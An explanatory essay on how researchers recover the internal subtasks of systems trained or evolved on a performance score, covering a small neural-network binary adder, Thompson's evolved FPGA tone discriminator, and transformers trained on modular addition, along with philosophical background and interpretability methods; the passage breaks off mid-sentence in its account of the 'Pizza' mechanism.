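# Recovering the internal subtasks of a system trained on a performance score

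## What recovering a subtask means

A neural network is a program built from many small numerical units. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, start out random, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them to improve a score, such as the number of games won, the number of puzzles solved, or how closely the output imitates human text. This score, the performance criterion, depends only on the network's outputs. The people who choose it do not specify the intermediate steps, and they usually do not know which steps the finished network carries out.

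A subtask is an intermediate job that contributes to the scored output, such as keeping track of a board or carrying a digit. A decomposition divides the system into parts, assigns each part a job and explains how the jobs combine. Researchers who examine a trained network usually start with a predicted decomposition. The one they report afterwards is the recovered decomposition, and the two often differ. Much of this work is now called mechanistic interpretability, but philosophers and psychologists argued over the same question decades ago, when they called neural networks "connectionist" models.

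### An adder without carries

In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Casey Primozic (2023) trained a network to add two 8-bit binary numbers. The network is small enough to print on a page. It has sixteen inputs, eight for each number, and eight outputs, all using −1 for a binary 0 and +1 for a binary 1. Sums too large for eight bits wrap around, so the correct output for 75 + 214 is 289 − 256, or 33.

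Primozic had seen small networks use their neurons as logic gates on other problems, and he expected this one to do the same, like a textbook adder. At each position, an adder's gates take in two digits and the carry from the position below, and put out one digit of the sum and a carry for the position above. He worried about long chains of carries. Adding 00000001 to 11111111 sets off a carry at the lowest position that has to travel through all the others, and he thought the network might need at least eight layers to handle it.

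He began with five layers and several thousand parameters (the weights plus a constant offset for each neuron), and nearly every training run reached a perfect or nearly perfect solution. So he cut the network to three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons, with 422 parameters in all, and it could still learn the task perfectly, though not on every run. "Perfectly" means on 32,385 input combinations, which he describes as all of them. But there are 65,536 ordered pairs of 8-bit numbers, and 32,385 is the number of unordered pairs of different values from a set of 255. If he counted that way, most of the missing cases are the same sums with the numbers swapped.

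A three-layer network has too few layers to move a carry through eight bit positions one layer at a time. In the first layer, Primozic found weights that double from bit to bit. One of the layer's twelve neurons has weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in size on four successive positions, the same for both numbers except for one sign. A digital-to-analogue converter works this way, turning a row of bits into a single voltage by giving each bit twice the strength of the one below it. Applying such weights to two numbers gives their sum as a single quantity. Primozic then plotted the neurons' outputs against the sum and saw smooth waves, with periods of 8, 4 and 32 in the examples he shows. Binary digits also switch at regular intervals as one counts upward, so a wave of the right period is already roughly a digit of the answer.

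A simplified example uses three-bit numbers, with inputs of 0 and 1. In binary, 5 is 101 and 6 is 110. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the neuron adds 4 + 1 and 4 + 2 to get 11. In this example, each wave is low in the first half of its cycle and high in the second.

| Period of the wave | Position of 11 in the cycle | Half of the cycle | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | first | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | second | 1 |
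| 2 | 1 | second | 1 |

The digits are 011, or 3, which is what 11 becomes when it wraps at 8. No step passes a carry from one position to the next. The sum 7 + 1, the three-bit version of the long chain, is no harder. The total is 8, so all three waves are back at the start of their cycles and the output is 000. In the real network, the two later layers mostly route and combine the waves, and flatten their tops and bottoms until the values are close to −1 and +1.

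It is a lovely result, but some of it came from the network's design. Primozic had designed the first layer's activation function himself (the function that turns a neuron's weighted total into its output), and its graph looks like one period of a flattened sine wave. When he replaced it with a plain sine, he got much the same solution, with weights at fractions of π. But a sine is, if anything, more wave-like, and he reports no run with an ordinary function in that layer. However, he had designed his function for binary logic. One neuron that uses it can act as any two-input gate, including exclusive-or, which a standard single neuron cannot. The network could therefore have built its solution from gates, but training produced a different one.

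His evidence has two further weaknesses. At intervals during training, he rounded weights that were already near round values and let the training recover, so he partly created the legible pattern himself. He also marvels that one output uses −sin(x/2) + sin(x/4) − sin(x/6), which is close to the shifted wave sin(x/2 + π). But shifting a sine by half a cycle only flips its sign, so the first term already equals the target exactly, and the other two still need an explanation.

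It is hard to tell from one hobby project how much of this carries over to other networks, but using waves to represent numbers is not unique to Primozic's design. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* reports that language models represent numbers with groups of circles. In *Growing Sparse Computational Graphs with RNNs*, Primozic later turned small trained networks into sparse graphs and worked out how they solved a variety of logic problems.

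### What the score leaves open

No part of Primozic's training procedure mentions a converter, or for that matter a carry. Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, describes the usual routine. The trainer presents an input, compares the network's response with the desired one, and changes the weights so that the next response to that input will lie closer to it. For the adder the comparison is a mean squared error. With eight outputs y₁ to y₈ and eight correct values t₁ to t₈,

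E = ⅛ [(y₁ − t₁)² + … + (y₈ − t₈)²].

For every weight w, the procedure computes the slope ∂E/∂w, which is the rate at which E changes as w increases. It then takes a small step in the direction that lowers E, replacing w with w − η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The slope for a weight in the first layer is found by multiplying the slopes along each path from that weight to the outputs and adding the products. Backpropagation computes this sum efficiently.

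E contains outputs and correct outputs and nothing else. Hidden neurons, the ones between input and output, have no correct values. If the third output is too low, every weight with a path to it shifts a little in the direction that raises it, whatever that weight was contributing before. (Artificial evolution works with less still: it keeps the variants that score best and discards the rest.)

According to Berkeley, the only constraint on the input properties that hidden units come to detect is that they must help solve the problem. In the adder, this means that any two pairs of numbers with different wrapped sums must remain distinguishable all the way to the output, or the network will get one of them wrong. Sometimes an analyst can work out in advance what a network will have to detect. Berkeley's example is a network that sorts valid from invalid arguments. If the arguments mix "if …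 then" with "or", the network has to respond to which connective is the main one. He and his colleagues analysed a network trained on such a set and found this sensitivity, along with "rules" that in many instances were close to the textbook rules of deduction. The score determines which distinctions the network must preserve, but leaves much freedom in how it encodes them and in what order it does the work.

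Simple algebra shows how much freedom there can be. Take two layers with no activation function between them. The first multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden values h, and the second multiplies h by W₂ to give the output y. Now pick any invertible matrix M, replace W₁ with MW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. The output is

y = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

exactly as before, on every possible input, while the hidden values have changed from h to Mh.

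Suppose the network receives two numbers, a and b, holds them unchanged in its hidden layer and adds them in its output layer. For 5 and 6, the hidden values are (5, 6) and the output is 11. Let M have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden values become a + b and a − b, or (11, −1), and the new output layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. The output is still 11. Someone who inspected the original network would report that the output layer adds the numbers. In the altered network, the hidden layer adds them, the output layer copies the sum, and one hidden neuron computes a difference that doesn't affect the output. Each report would be correct for its network, and the two networks would get the same score on any measure based on outputs.

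An activation function between the layers rules out most choices of M. It always allows the neurons to be renumbered, and a few functions also allow their signs to be flipped, but neither change would mislead anybody. However, large networks contain purely linear stretches, and formal results show that non-uniqueness extends beyond linear layers.

Two systems can also produce the same outputs while computing the same function by different procedures. Berkeley's example is multiplication. Pocket calculators, he says, use multiplication *à la russe* instead of the method schoolchildren learn, because it is easier to build in digital circuits. (This method multiplies 5 by 6 by halving the 5 repeatedly and dropping remainders, which gives 5, 2, 1; doubling the 6 alongside, which gives 6, 12, 24; and adding the doubled numbers that stand next to odd ones, 6 + 24 = 30.) A calculator's user has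 no straightforward way to tell which method it uses. Using the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's terms, Berkeley calls systems weakly equivalent if they match only in their inputs and outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also compute the function in the same way. Claiming to have recovered a system's decomposition means claiming strong equivalence.

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of the gap between answers and procedure. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for, say, an hour and tries to tell which is which. English has finitely many words, so the list of all strings of sentences that a typist could type within the hour is finite, though extremely long. Block imagines a large, well-funded team going through the list and keeping the strings that read as a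 conversation in which at least one party talks sense.

The machine needs only this list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The judge will get a sensible reply to anything they type, but the machine has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact conversation.

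Block does not conclude that every machine built by people lacks intelligence. He says a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would show an intelligence of its own, whereas his list only reflects the intelligence of the people who compiled it. He also doesn't require intelligent beings to work as humans do. Martians with quite different inner processes could be fully intelligent, and his argument needs only one kind of process that disqualifies its owner. Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. They disagree about the word "intelligence", but both can accept that success in an imitation test does not establish how the machine produces its answers.

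A lookup table for 8-bit addition is small enough to build and would score as well as any adder. It has 65,536 entries of eight bits each, or about 524,000 bits. Primozic's network has 422 parameters, which even at 32 bits each come to about 13,500 bits, so it cannot be storing the table entry by entry. He could not have learned this from the outputs, because a table could produce the same ones. He needed a fact about the inside of the system, in this case its size.

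### The working system comes first

Primozic imagined gates and carries before he looked, which fits the advice of the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr held that we have to understand an information-processing machine at three levels, and McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, retells his example of a cash register. The computational level concerns what the device does and why, which for a cash register means the theory of addition. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how it does this, perhaps with Arabic numerals, adding the lowest digits first and carrying when a column exceeds 9. The implementation level is the physical one, where the digits may be notches on a metal wheel or electrical states in a circuit. Marr thought an algorithm is easier to understand from the nature of the problem than from the mechanism that embodies it, so he worked from the top down. *Interactive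 Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure* (2023) remarks that his analysis hardly addresses how the middle level might emerge from the neurons below.

The philosopher Andy Clark saw early on that training a network before analysing how it works would change the order of explanation. Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, begins from what he calls a competence model, an abstract description of the structure of a solution. Classical cognitive science expected the actual processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of that model. Programmers of the period accordingly analysed the task first, then wrote a program that embodied the analysis. With a network, researchers choose a score, train the network on it, and analyse its subtasks only once it works, if at all.

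Clark separates two ways the classical theory might still relate to the network. On the account he calls Newtonian, which he takes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network does not produce that behaviour by using knowledge of the theory. On the "rogue" account, the network contains two systems, or one system with two aspects, and one of the two embodies the theory. The binary adder looks purely Newtonian, because the rule for carrying predicts every output Primozic checked but does not describe any of the steps the network takes to produce them.

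Clark's later essay *Dealing in Futures* criticizes the whole habit of treating a symbolic competence theory as "the starting point and explanatory core" of the science. Clark expects that researchers will have to explain inner representations rather than assume them, and that many of these representations will be far from anything in everyday vocabulary. Networks also tend to store many items in the same set of weights. According to the review *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Clark's 1994 book *Associative Engines* counts this "superpositional storage" among the chief attractions of such models. It also makes it harder to find a separate part for each job.

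The reversal has limits because, as McClamrock argues, low-level detail is endless and what stands out in it can mislead. A student who believed that the heart is a noisemaker would measure the resonance of its chambers. The same processor instruction may set the carry digit of an addition at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another, so its job cannot be determined without knowing its context. Primozic could interpret the doubling weights because he knew that the task was binary addition and had met digital-to-analogue converters before. Analysts of trained networks therefore still start from a guess about the task, but the guess is now a hypothesis that may not fit the existing network.

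McClamrock also sensibly notes that the fit need not be exact. An adder that makes overflow errors only on enormous numbers still counts as an adder for most purposes, but one that errs on anything above 7 probably does not.

### Probes, ablations, patches and circuits

Researchers test their guesses with a few methods. The two small networks from the matrix example, one with hidden values (5, 6) and the other with (11, −1), show how each method can go wrong.

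A probe is a small classifier, trained separately to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations, the numbers its parts produce on a given input. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe may even compute the quantity itself. For example, a probe on the hidden values (5, 6) can output the sum 11 before the network has added anything, because adding two numbers takes only a single weighted sum.

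Ablation means removing or neutralising a part to see what the system loses. A loss shows that the behaviour depended on the part, but not what the part does, and the absence of a loss can mean that another part compensated. Setting the second hidden value to zero lowers the output from 11 to 5 in the (5, 6) network but leaves it at 11 in the (11, −1) network. The choice of replacement value also matters. In Primozic's adder, an input of zero represents neither binary digit, so it puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the resulting errors may be a poor guide to how the network normally works.

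Activation patching avoids some of this trouble by replacing an activation with the value it had on another input and measuring the effect on the output. It can show that a difference between the two inputs reaches the output through that part of the network, but not how the network computed the value. For example, copying the first network's second hidden value from a run on 5 and 2 into a run on 5 and 6 changes the output from 11 to 7. This is good evidence that the neuron carries the second number, but only for these inputs, and someone still has to choose the pairs well.

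A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the analyst, carries out one behaviour. If the behaviour survives when everything outside the subset is disabled, the subset is sufficient for that behaviour on the inputs tried. Other subsets might also be sufficient, and the analyst might still have described the steps inside this one incorrectly. Faithfulness is how closely a proposed decomposition of the behaviour into steps matches what the network computes, including when someone interferes with the network. Identifiability means that only one explanation passes the tests set for it.

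### Three grades of recovery

"The network tracks the board" or "the network carries the digit" can mean at least three things, and many disagreements come from confusing them. The weakest claim is that the quantity can be read out of the network. A stronger claim is that the network uses the quantity, so changing it inside the network changes the output accordingly. The strongest is that we know how the network computes the quantity from its inputs and what later parts do with it.

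In the three-bit adder example, the first neuron's total is 8 or more exactly when the addition overflows. An analyst who expected the system to use carries could train a probe on that total to predict whether there is a carry out of the top position, and the probe would be right every time. Its accuracy would seem to confirm the predicted decomposition, even though the system passes no carries.

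Showing that a network uses a quantity takes an intervention. If the total drives the output, then raising it from 11 to 12 while the inputs stay at 5 and 6 should change the answer from 3 to 4, and removing the wave of period 8 should make the highest digit wrong without affecting the other two. Primozic reports no such test. He made the strongest claim directly, by reading the weights. That is reasonable with only 422 of them, because in so small a network the weights are the whole mechanism and anyone can check the arithmetic. His account of the first layer is convincing on those grounds. He says mainly that the later layers route and combine, and nobody has yet switched off the leftover sine terms there to see which digits go wrong.

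## A circuit evolved to tell two tones apart

Primozic explained his adder by reading its 422 weights. More than 25 years earlier, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had an equally complete description of an even smaller system, specified by 1,800 bits, but could not say how it worked. The system was an electronic circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson evolved the circuit instead of designing it, and published the experiment in 1996 as *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*.

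He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by writing new bits into its memory. His chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has 64 × 64 cells, and he used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and contains a function unit that can act as any two-input logic gate or as a multiplexer, which uses one input to choose between two others. Each of the cell's four outputs carries either the function unit's result or a signal coming in from another side, so a cell can pass its neighbours' signals through while it computes something else. Configuring each cell takes 18 bits, so configuring all 100 takes 1,800.

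### What an engineer would have built

The obvious design has a timing reference, a counter and a comparison. As Davidson (1997) describes it in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, a clock ticks at a steady rate, and the circuit counts the ticks between one peak of the input and the next. With a 1 MHz clock, the 1 kHz tone would give 1,000 ticks per cycle and the 10 kHz tone would give 100, so any threshold in between would separate them.

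Thompson agreed that the task would be trivially easy with a clock, or with external components that charge and discharge at a known rate. He supplied neither, and many people thought the task could not be done without them. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to cross a cell, so even a path through all hundred cells would take under 500 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds.

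A circuit can make its own clock by sending a signal round a ring of cells. According to Davidson, Thompson thought this unlikely to evolve because the ring would need far more than a hundred cells. That estimate must refer to a ring slow enough to time the tones by itself. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) built ring oscillators by hand from a single column of logic blocks on a modern chip, and the oscillators ran at about 9.5 MHz. At that rate, a circuit would also need cells for a counter, which would have to count 950 ticks for one tone and 9,500 for the other.

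In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands of the Sussex group give a general argument for not planning any of this. They say that people design complex systems by "divide and conquer", splitting the whole into modules that barely interact so that they can work on one without worrying about the rest. But some complex systems have no such division, or none that anyone can see in advance. Artificial evolution needs only a score for the whole system. The group offers natural evolution as proof that this can work "given appropriate resources", and concedes that the main drawback is the very large number of trials required.

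The argument is about the search for a design. Even if nobody divided the circuit into parts beforehand, the finished circuit might have parts with separate jobs, and the only way to find out is to examine it.

### The score and the run

Thompson began with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, with no simulation, and played it ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. The score was

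fitness = (1/10) |k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings)|,

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973.

A circuit scores well if its average output differs greatly between the two tones. The vertical bars make the direction of the difference irrelevant. The constants correct a measurement error. A circuit that copies its input should score zero, because a square wave is high for half the time at either frequency, but the integrator's readings for the two copied waves differed slightly (by about 0.7 per cent, to judge from the constants). With both constants set to 1, this error gave copying circuits a small advantage, and the search never got past them. Earlier runs had also failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, which gave no credit for small improvements. Thompson therefore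 had to work quite hard on the score, although he did not have to divide the task into steps.

The best circuit of each generation survived unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of parents chosen by rank, with the top circuit producing, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. Parents swapped sections of their strings with probability 0.7, and an average of 2.7 bits changed at random in each new string. Testing one circuit took about five seconds, so testing 5,000 generations of 50 circuits comes to about two weeks. The whole run took two to three weeks.

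The best circuit's output changed as follows.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 V | steady 5 V |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional low pulses | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high | mostly low |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 4,100 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |

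By generation 1,100 the response to 1 kHz was almost perfectly steady, but by 1,400 the population had lost this behaviour and was producing strange waveforms that separated the tones better. Thompson says the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Some time before generation 2,800 the high and low outputs swapped, which did not lower the score.

A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally sits at one extreme or the other, which engineers treat as 0 or 1. Digital designers follow rules that give every gate time to reach an extreme before its inputs change again. Nothing in the score enforced those rules, so the cells could behave as the continuous amplifiers they physically are, which explains the absurd waveforms.

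The fifty strings in the population had become close relatives before the score began to rise. Textbooks on genetic algorithms would lead one to expect the search to be more or less over by then. Thompson and colleagues expect a search to continue from there, partly through mutations that change nothing at first. For example, if two bits score only when both are 1, going from 00 to 01 gains nothing, but one more change can then produce 11. A population can drift a long way through such neutral steps before it finds an improvement.

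### Fixing cells at a constant value

Thompson's wiring diagram of the finished circuit showed a tangle of feedback loops. He first traced every route a signal could take to the output and discarded everything else, which removed about half the cells and wires.

Next he tried ablation. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its function unit's output at 0 or 1, and measured the score again. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed. It then tried another. Repeating this builds up a large set of cells that can all be fixed at the same time without lowering performance.

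Some cells in the top-left corner mattered so little that the procedure's test did not detect the loss from fixing any one of them, even though Thompson had made the test more rigorous than the one used during evolution. Once the program had fixed them all, the combined damage was obvious. He had to finish by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change to catch rare spikes.

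The working circuit that remained had 32 cells. A few of them, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no marked connection leading to the output. Fixing one of the grey cells in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Fixing another, at the bottom right, degraded the circuit severely, even though its function unit's output was not connected to anything. Two active connections did pass through this cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suspected a very local influence on neighbouring components, through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

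The two tests conflict, because interfering with a cell that the wiring diagram rules out still affects the circuit's behavior. The diagram accurately recorded the configuration, but it showed only the connections that the chip's makers had intended.

### Heat, cold and another part of the chip

If the circuit had no clock, its timing had to come from the physical properties of its components, which vary with temperature. During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 °C, give or take five degrees. At that temperature the finished circuit gave a steady 5 V for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 V for those below 1.6 kHz. For frequencies in between, its output pulsed between the two voltages. The two tones it had evolved to separate were well outside this middle range.

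Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The whole response shifted along the frequency scale. When hot, the circuit gave brief low pulses during the 10 kHz tone, and when cold it gave brief high ones during the 1 kHz tone. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, which Thompson thought was all that could reasonably be expected.

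He also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit did worse, but another worked perfectly. The circuits evidently depended on local details of the silicon, but a small change to the configuration could make up for a move.

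### What the later analysis explained

In 1997 Thompson still told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works". He guessed that the feedback loops made delayed copies of the signal that interfered with the original. His colleague Paul Layzell was building a circuit board on which they could measure every component with analogue instruments, which they could not do on the FPGA.

Thompson and Layzell got much further in a later analysis, which they began by treating the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates. Drawn this way, the circuit had three parts, which they labelled A, B and C. The loops in A and B contain gates such as AND, whose output is 0 whenever either input is 0. When the tone is in the high half of its cycle, a cascade of these gates breaks every loop in A and B. Both parts come to rest within 20 nanoseconds and stay at rest until the input drops. Part C is built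 around a multiplexer that feeds its output back to itself, so it can hold the circuit's output steady.

They then tried single pulses. A short high pulse switched the output to 5 V and a long one switched it back to 0 V, each within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The length of the low stretches made no difference. The circuit therefore measures how long its input stays high, about 500 microseconds for one tone and 50 for the other, and does not measure frequency directly. In Thompson's square waves, pulse length and frequency always changed together, so the score could not have shown which one the circuit measured.

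This was puzzling because the circuit appeared to be completely inactive during the pulse it was measuring. Thompson and Layzell found that its power consumption fell to the resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time. This sometimes upset or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling the pulses apart, and none of these signals changed during the pulse. Finally, they built a detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too brief to see at a pin, and it detected none.

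It helped to go back through the run to the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, this circuit's output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length, whereas its immediate predecessor's output always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations between them had changed only things like the source of an input that a cell did not use.

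Part A of the final circuit has similar oscillations. When the input drops and releases the loops, A starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the length of the pulse, and B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to reproduce it in simulation, but they did not find out what sets A's starting state. No simulation of the whole circuit worked, and neither did a copy built from separate multiplexer chips. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, self-heating and metastability (the tendency of a gate to hover between 0 and 1). Their best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

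The recovered decomposition is incomplete. Some unidentified mechanism stores the length of the pulse, A converts it into a pattern of oscillation, and B and C convert the pattern into an answer and hold it. An engineer would recognise the last stage as a kind of comparison but would find no counter. Nobody has identified the part that keeps time, which anyone would have expected to find first. The partial account was still useful because it showed that every high half-cycle resets the logic to the same state, which makes it very unlikely that the circuit would one day drift into new behaviour.

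### The "unconnected" cells in popular accounts

Popular accounts usually focus on the grey cells. Davidson counts five of them besides 32 essential cells, and says the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected the five. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives a total of 37 cells and says that disabling any one of the five left the circuit unable to tell the tones apart. It says the five probably influenced the circuit through magnetic fields.

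Thompson's measurements don't support the stronger version. He counted 32 cells in the working circuit, and only the bottom-right cell caused severe trouble when held constant. The later analysis describes a milder effect still, in which the output became less reliable and occasionally jumped briefly to a wrong value.

Electromagnetic coupling was one of Thompson's early suggestions, but he and Layzell later noticed that every grey cell lies on or right beside the path that carries A's signals to B and C. The delays along that path are critical, and changing them in simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells, so the cells seem to fine-tune those delays. How a neighbouring cell alters a delay is a question about the physics of the silicon, and nothing in the evidence points specifically to magnetism.

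Davidson also reports that the circuit used less than a tenth of the components a human designer would have needed. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim a significant saving, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

### Repeating the experiment

For a long time hardly anyone could try work of this kind, because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon afterwards and other manufacturers kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret. Whitley and colleagues recount that it became possible again when enthusiasts reverse-engineered the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip.

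Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve a simpler circuit from Thompson's early work, an oscillator with a set frequency. Their version reached its target in about 75 generations, although its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz. They loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at around 30 kHz. Thompson's circuit is evidently not the only one that depends on the particular chip it evolved on. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The output recovered when the chip cooled. In 2021 they were still working on the tone discriminator.

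A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported success with that task too, using an iCE40 set up to mimic the old Xilinx chip. Its method allowed more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. Evolution can therefore produce a tone discriminator on more than one kind of chip. The new circuit may keep time differently from the old one, so it would be worthwhile to compare them.

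## Networks trained on modular addition

Nobody managed to simulate Thompson's whole circuit, apparently because part of its mechanism depended on the physics of one chip. A neural network on a digital computer has no such dependence, so anyone can copy its weights exactly and run it on every possible input. Researchers have done this many times with networks that add two numbers modulo p. They agree on most of the findings, but after several years they still disagree about how these networks combine the two numbers.

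Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The binary adder added modulo 256. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract p if the total was p or more.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113. The network learns an embedding, a list of 128 values, to represent each number. These lists start out random, so they initially contain no information about the order of the numbers, such as that 5 comes after 4. Four attention heads bring information about the two numbers, a and b, together in one position, and a middle layer of 512 neurons processes it. These neurons use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive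 inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The output layer produces a logit, or unnormalised score, for each of the 113 possible answers, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

Training minimises a loss that falls as the correct answer's logit rises above the others. If all 113 logits were equal, the loss would be ln 113, or about 4.7.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps, known as grokking, in 2022.

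### Adding angles

According to Nanda and colleagues, the finished network treats numbers as angles. Its embedding places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which says how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. The network stores the position as cos wa and sin wa, does the same for b, and adds the angles with the school identities

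cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

To score a candidate answer c, the output layer uses one more identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc.

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is less than 1 for every other candidate. The network does not need to subtract 113 from a large total, because adding 113 leads back to the same angle.

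With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones. Whichever frequency the network uses, the right answer scores 1 and two wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely added up the results from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and the answer that is one too high scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.0.

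The first evidence is in the embedding. Its Fourier transform, which rewrites it as a sum of waves, has appreciable weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. The later layers use five of the six. The matrix that maps the middle neurons to the logits has about ten independent directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the neurons' activations follow cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance.

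Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, whereas deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the middle layer's activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same logit. This is good evidence that the network uses the waves it contains.

The account is weaker on how the network multiplies cos wa by cos wb. A ReLU neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, so it doesn't multiply them directly. Attention can multiply, because it scales the information from one position by a weight that depends on another, and two of the four heads did approximate such products. Nanda and colleagues also fitted products of sines and cosines to the outputs of the 512 middle neurons. For 433 of them, products at a single frequency explained over 85 per cent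 of the variance. These fits describe the neurons' outputs but do not explain how the layer produces them.

### Why test accuracy jumps late

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured how much the network relied on them at each stage. To calculate what they call restricted loss, they deleted everything except the five frequencies from the logits. For excluded loss, they deleted only the five frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. Memorised answers should survive that deletion quite well, because they are spread over all the frequencies.

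| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

By the time test accuracy jumps, the network has been building the general method for thousands of passes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which interferes with the general method's output on new pairs. Some of this noise may remain after training, which would explain why deleting the other frequencies improved the finished network.

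The memorised answers disappear because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. This favours methods that get good logits from smaller weights. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks didn't grok. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and hypothesises that only these two kinds of circuit matter to the loss for modular addition.

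### The Pizza account

Zhong, Liu and colleagues gave the method of adding angles its usual name, the Clock, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They then trained a network that should not be able to use this method. With p = 59, they set the attention weights to a constant, so attention could only add the embeddings of a and b. The network still learned the task perfectly, and its embeddings still formed circles.

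Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives the midpoint between them:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2. All pairs with the same sum modulo p share that line, though some of their midpoints fall on opposite sides of the centre. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. To get from the slice to the answer, the network has to double the angle, which also makes the two sides of the line equivalent. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons make an absolute value. The logit for c comes out proportional to

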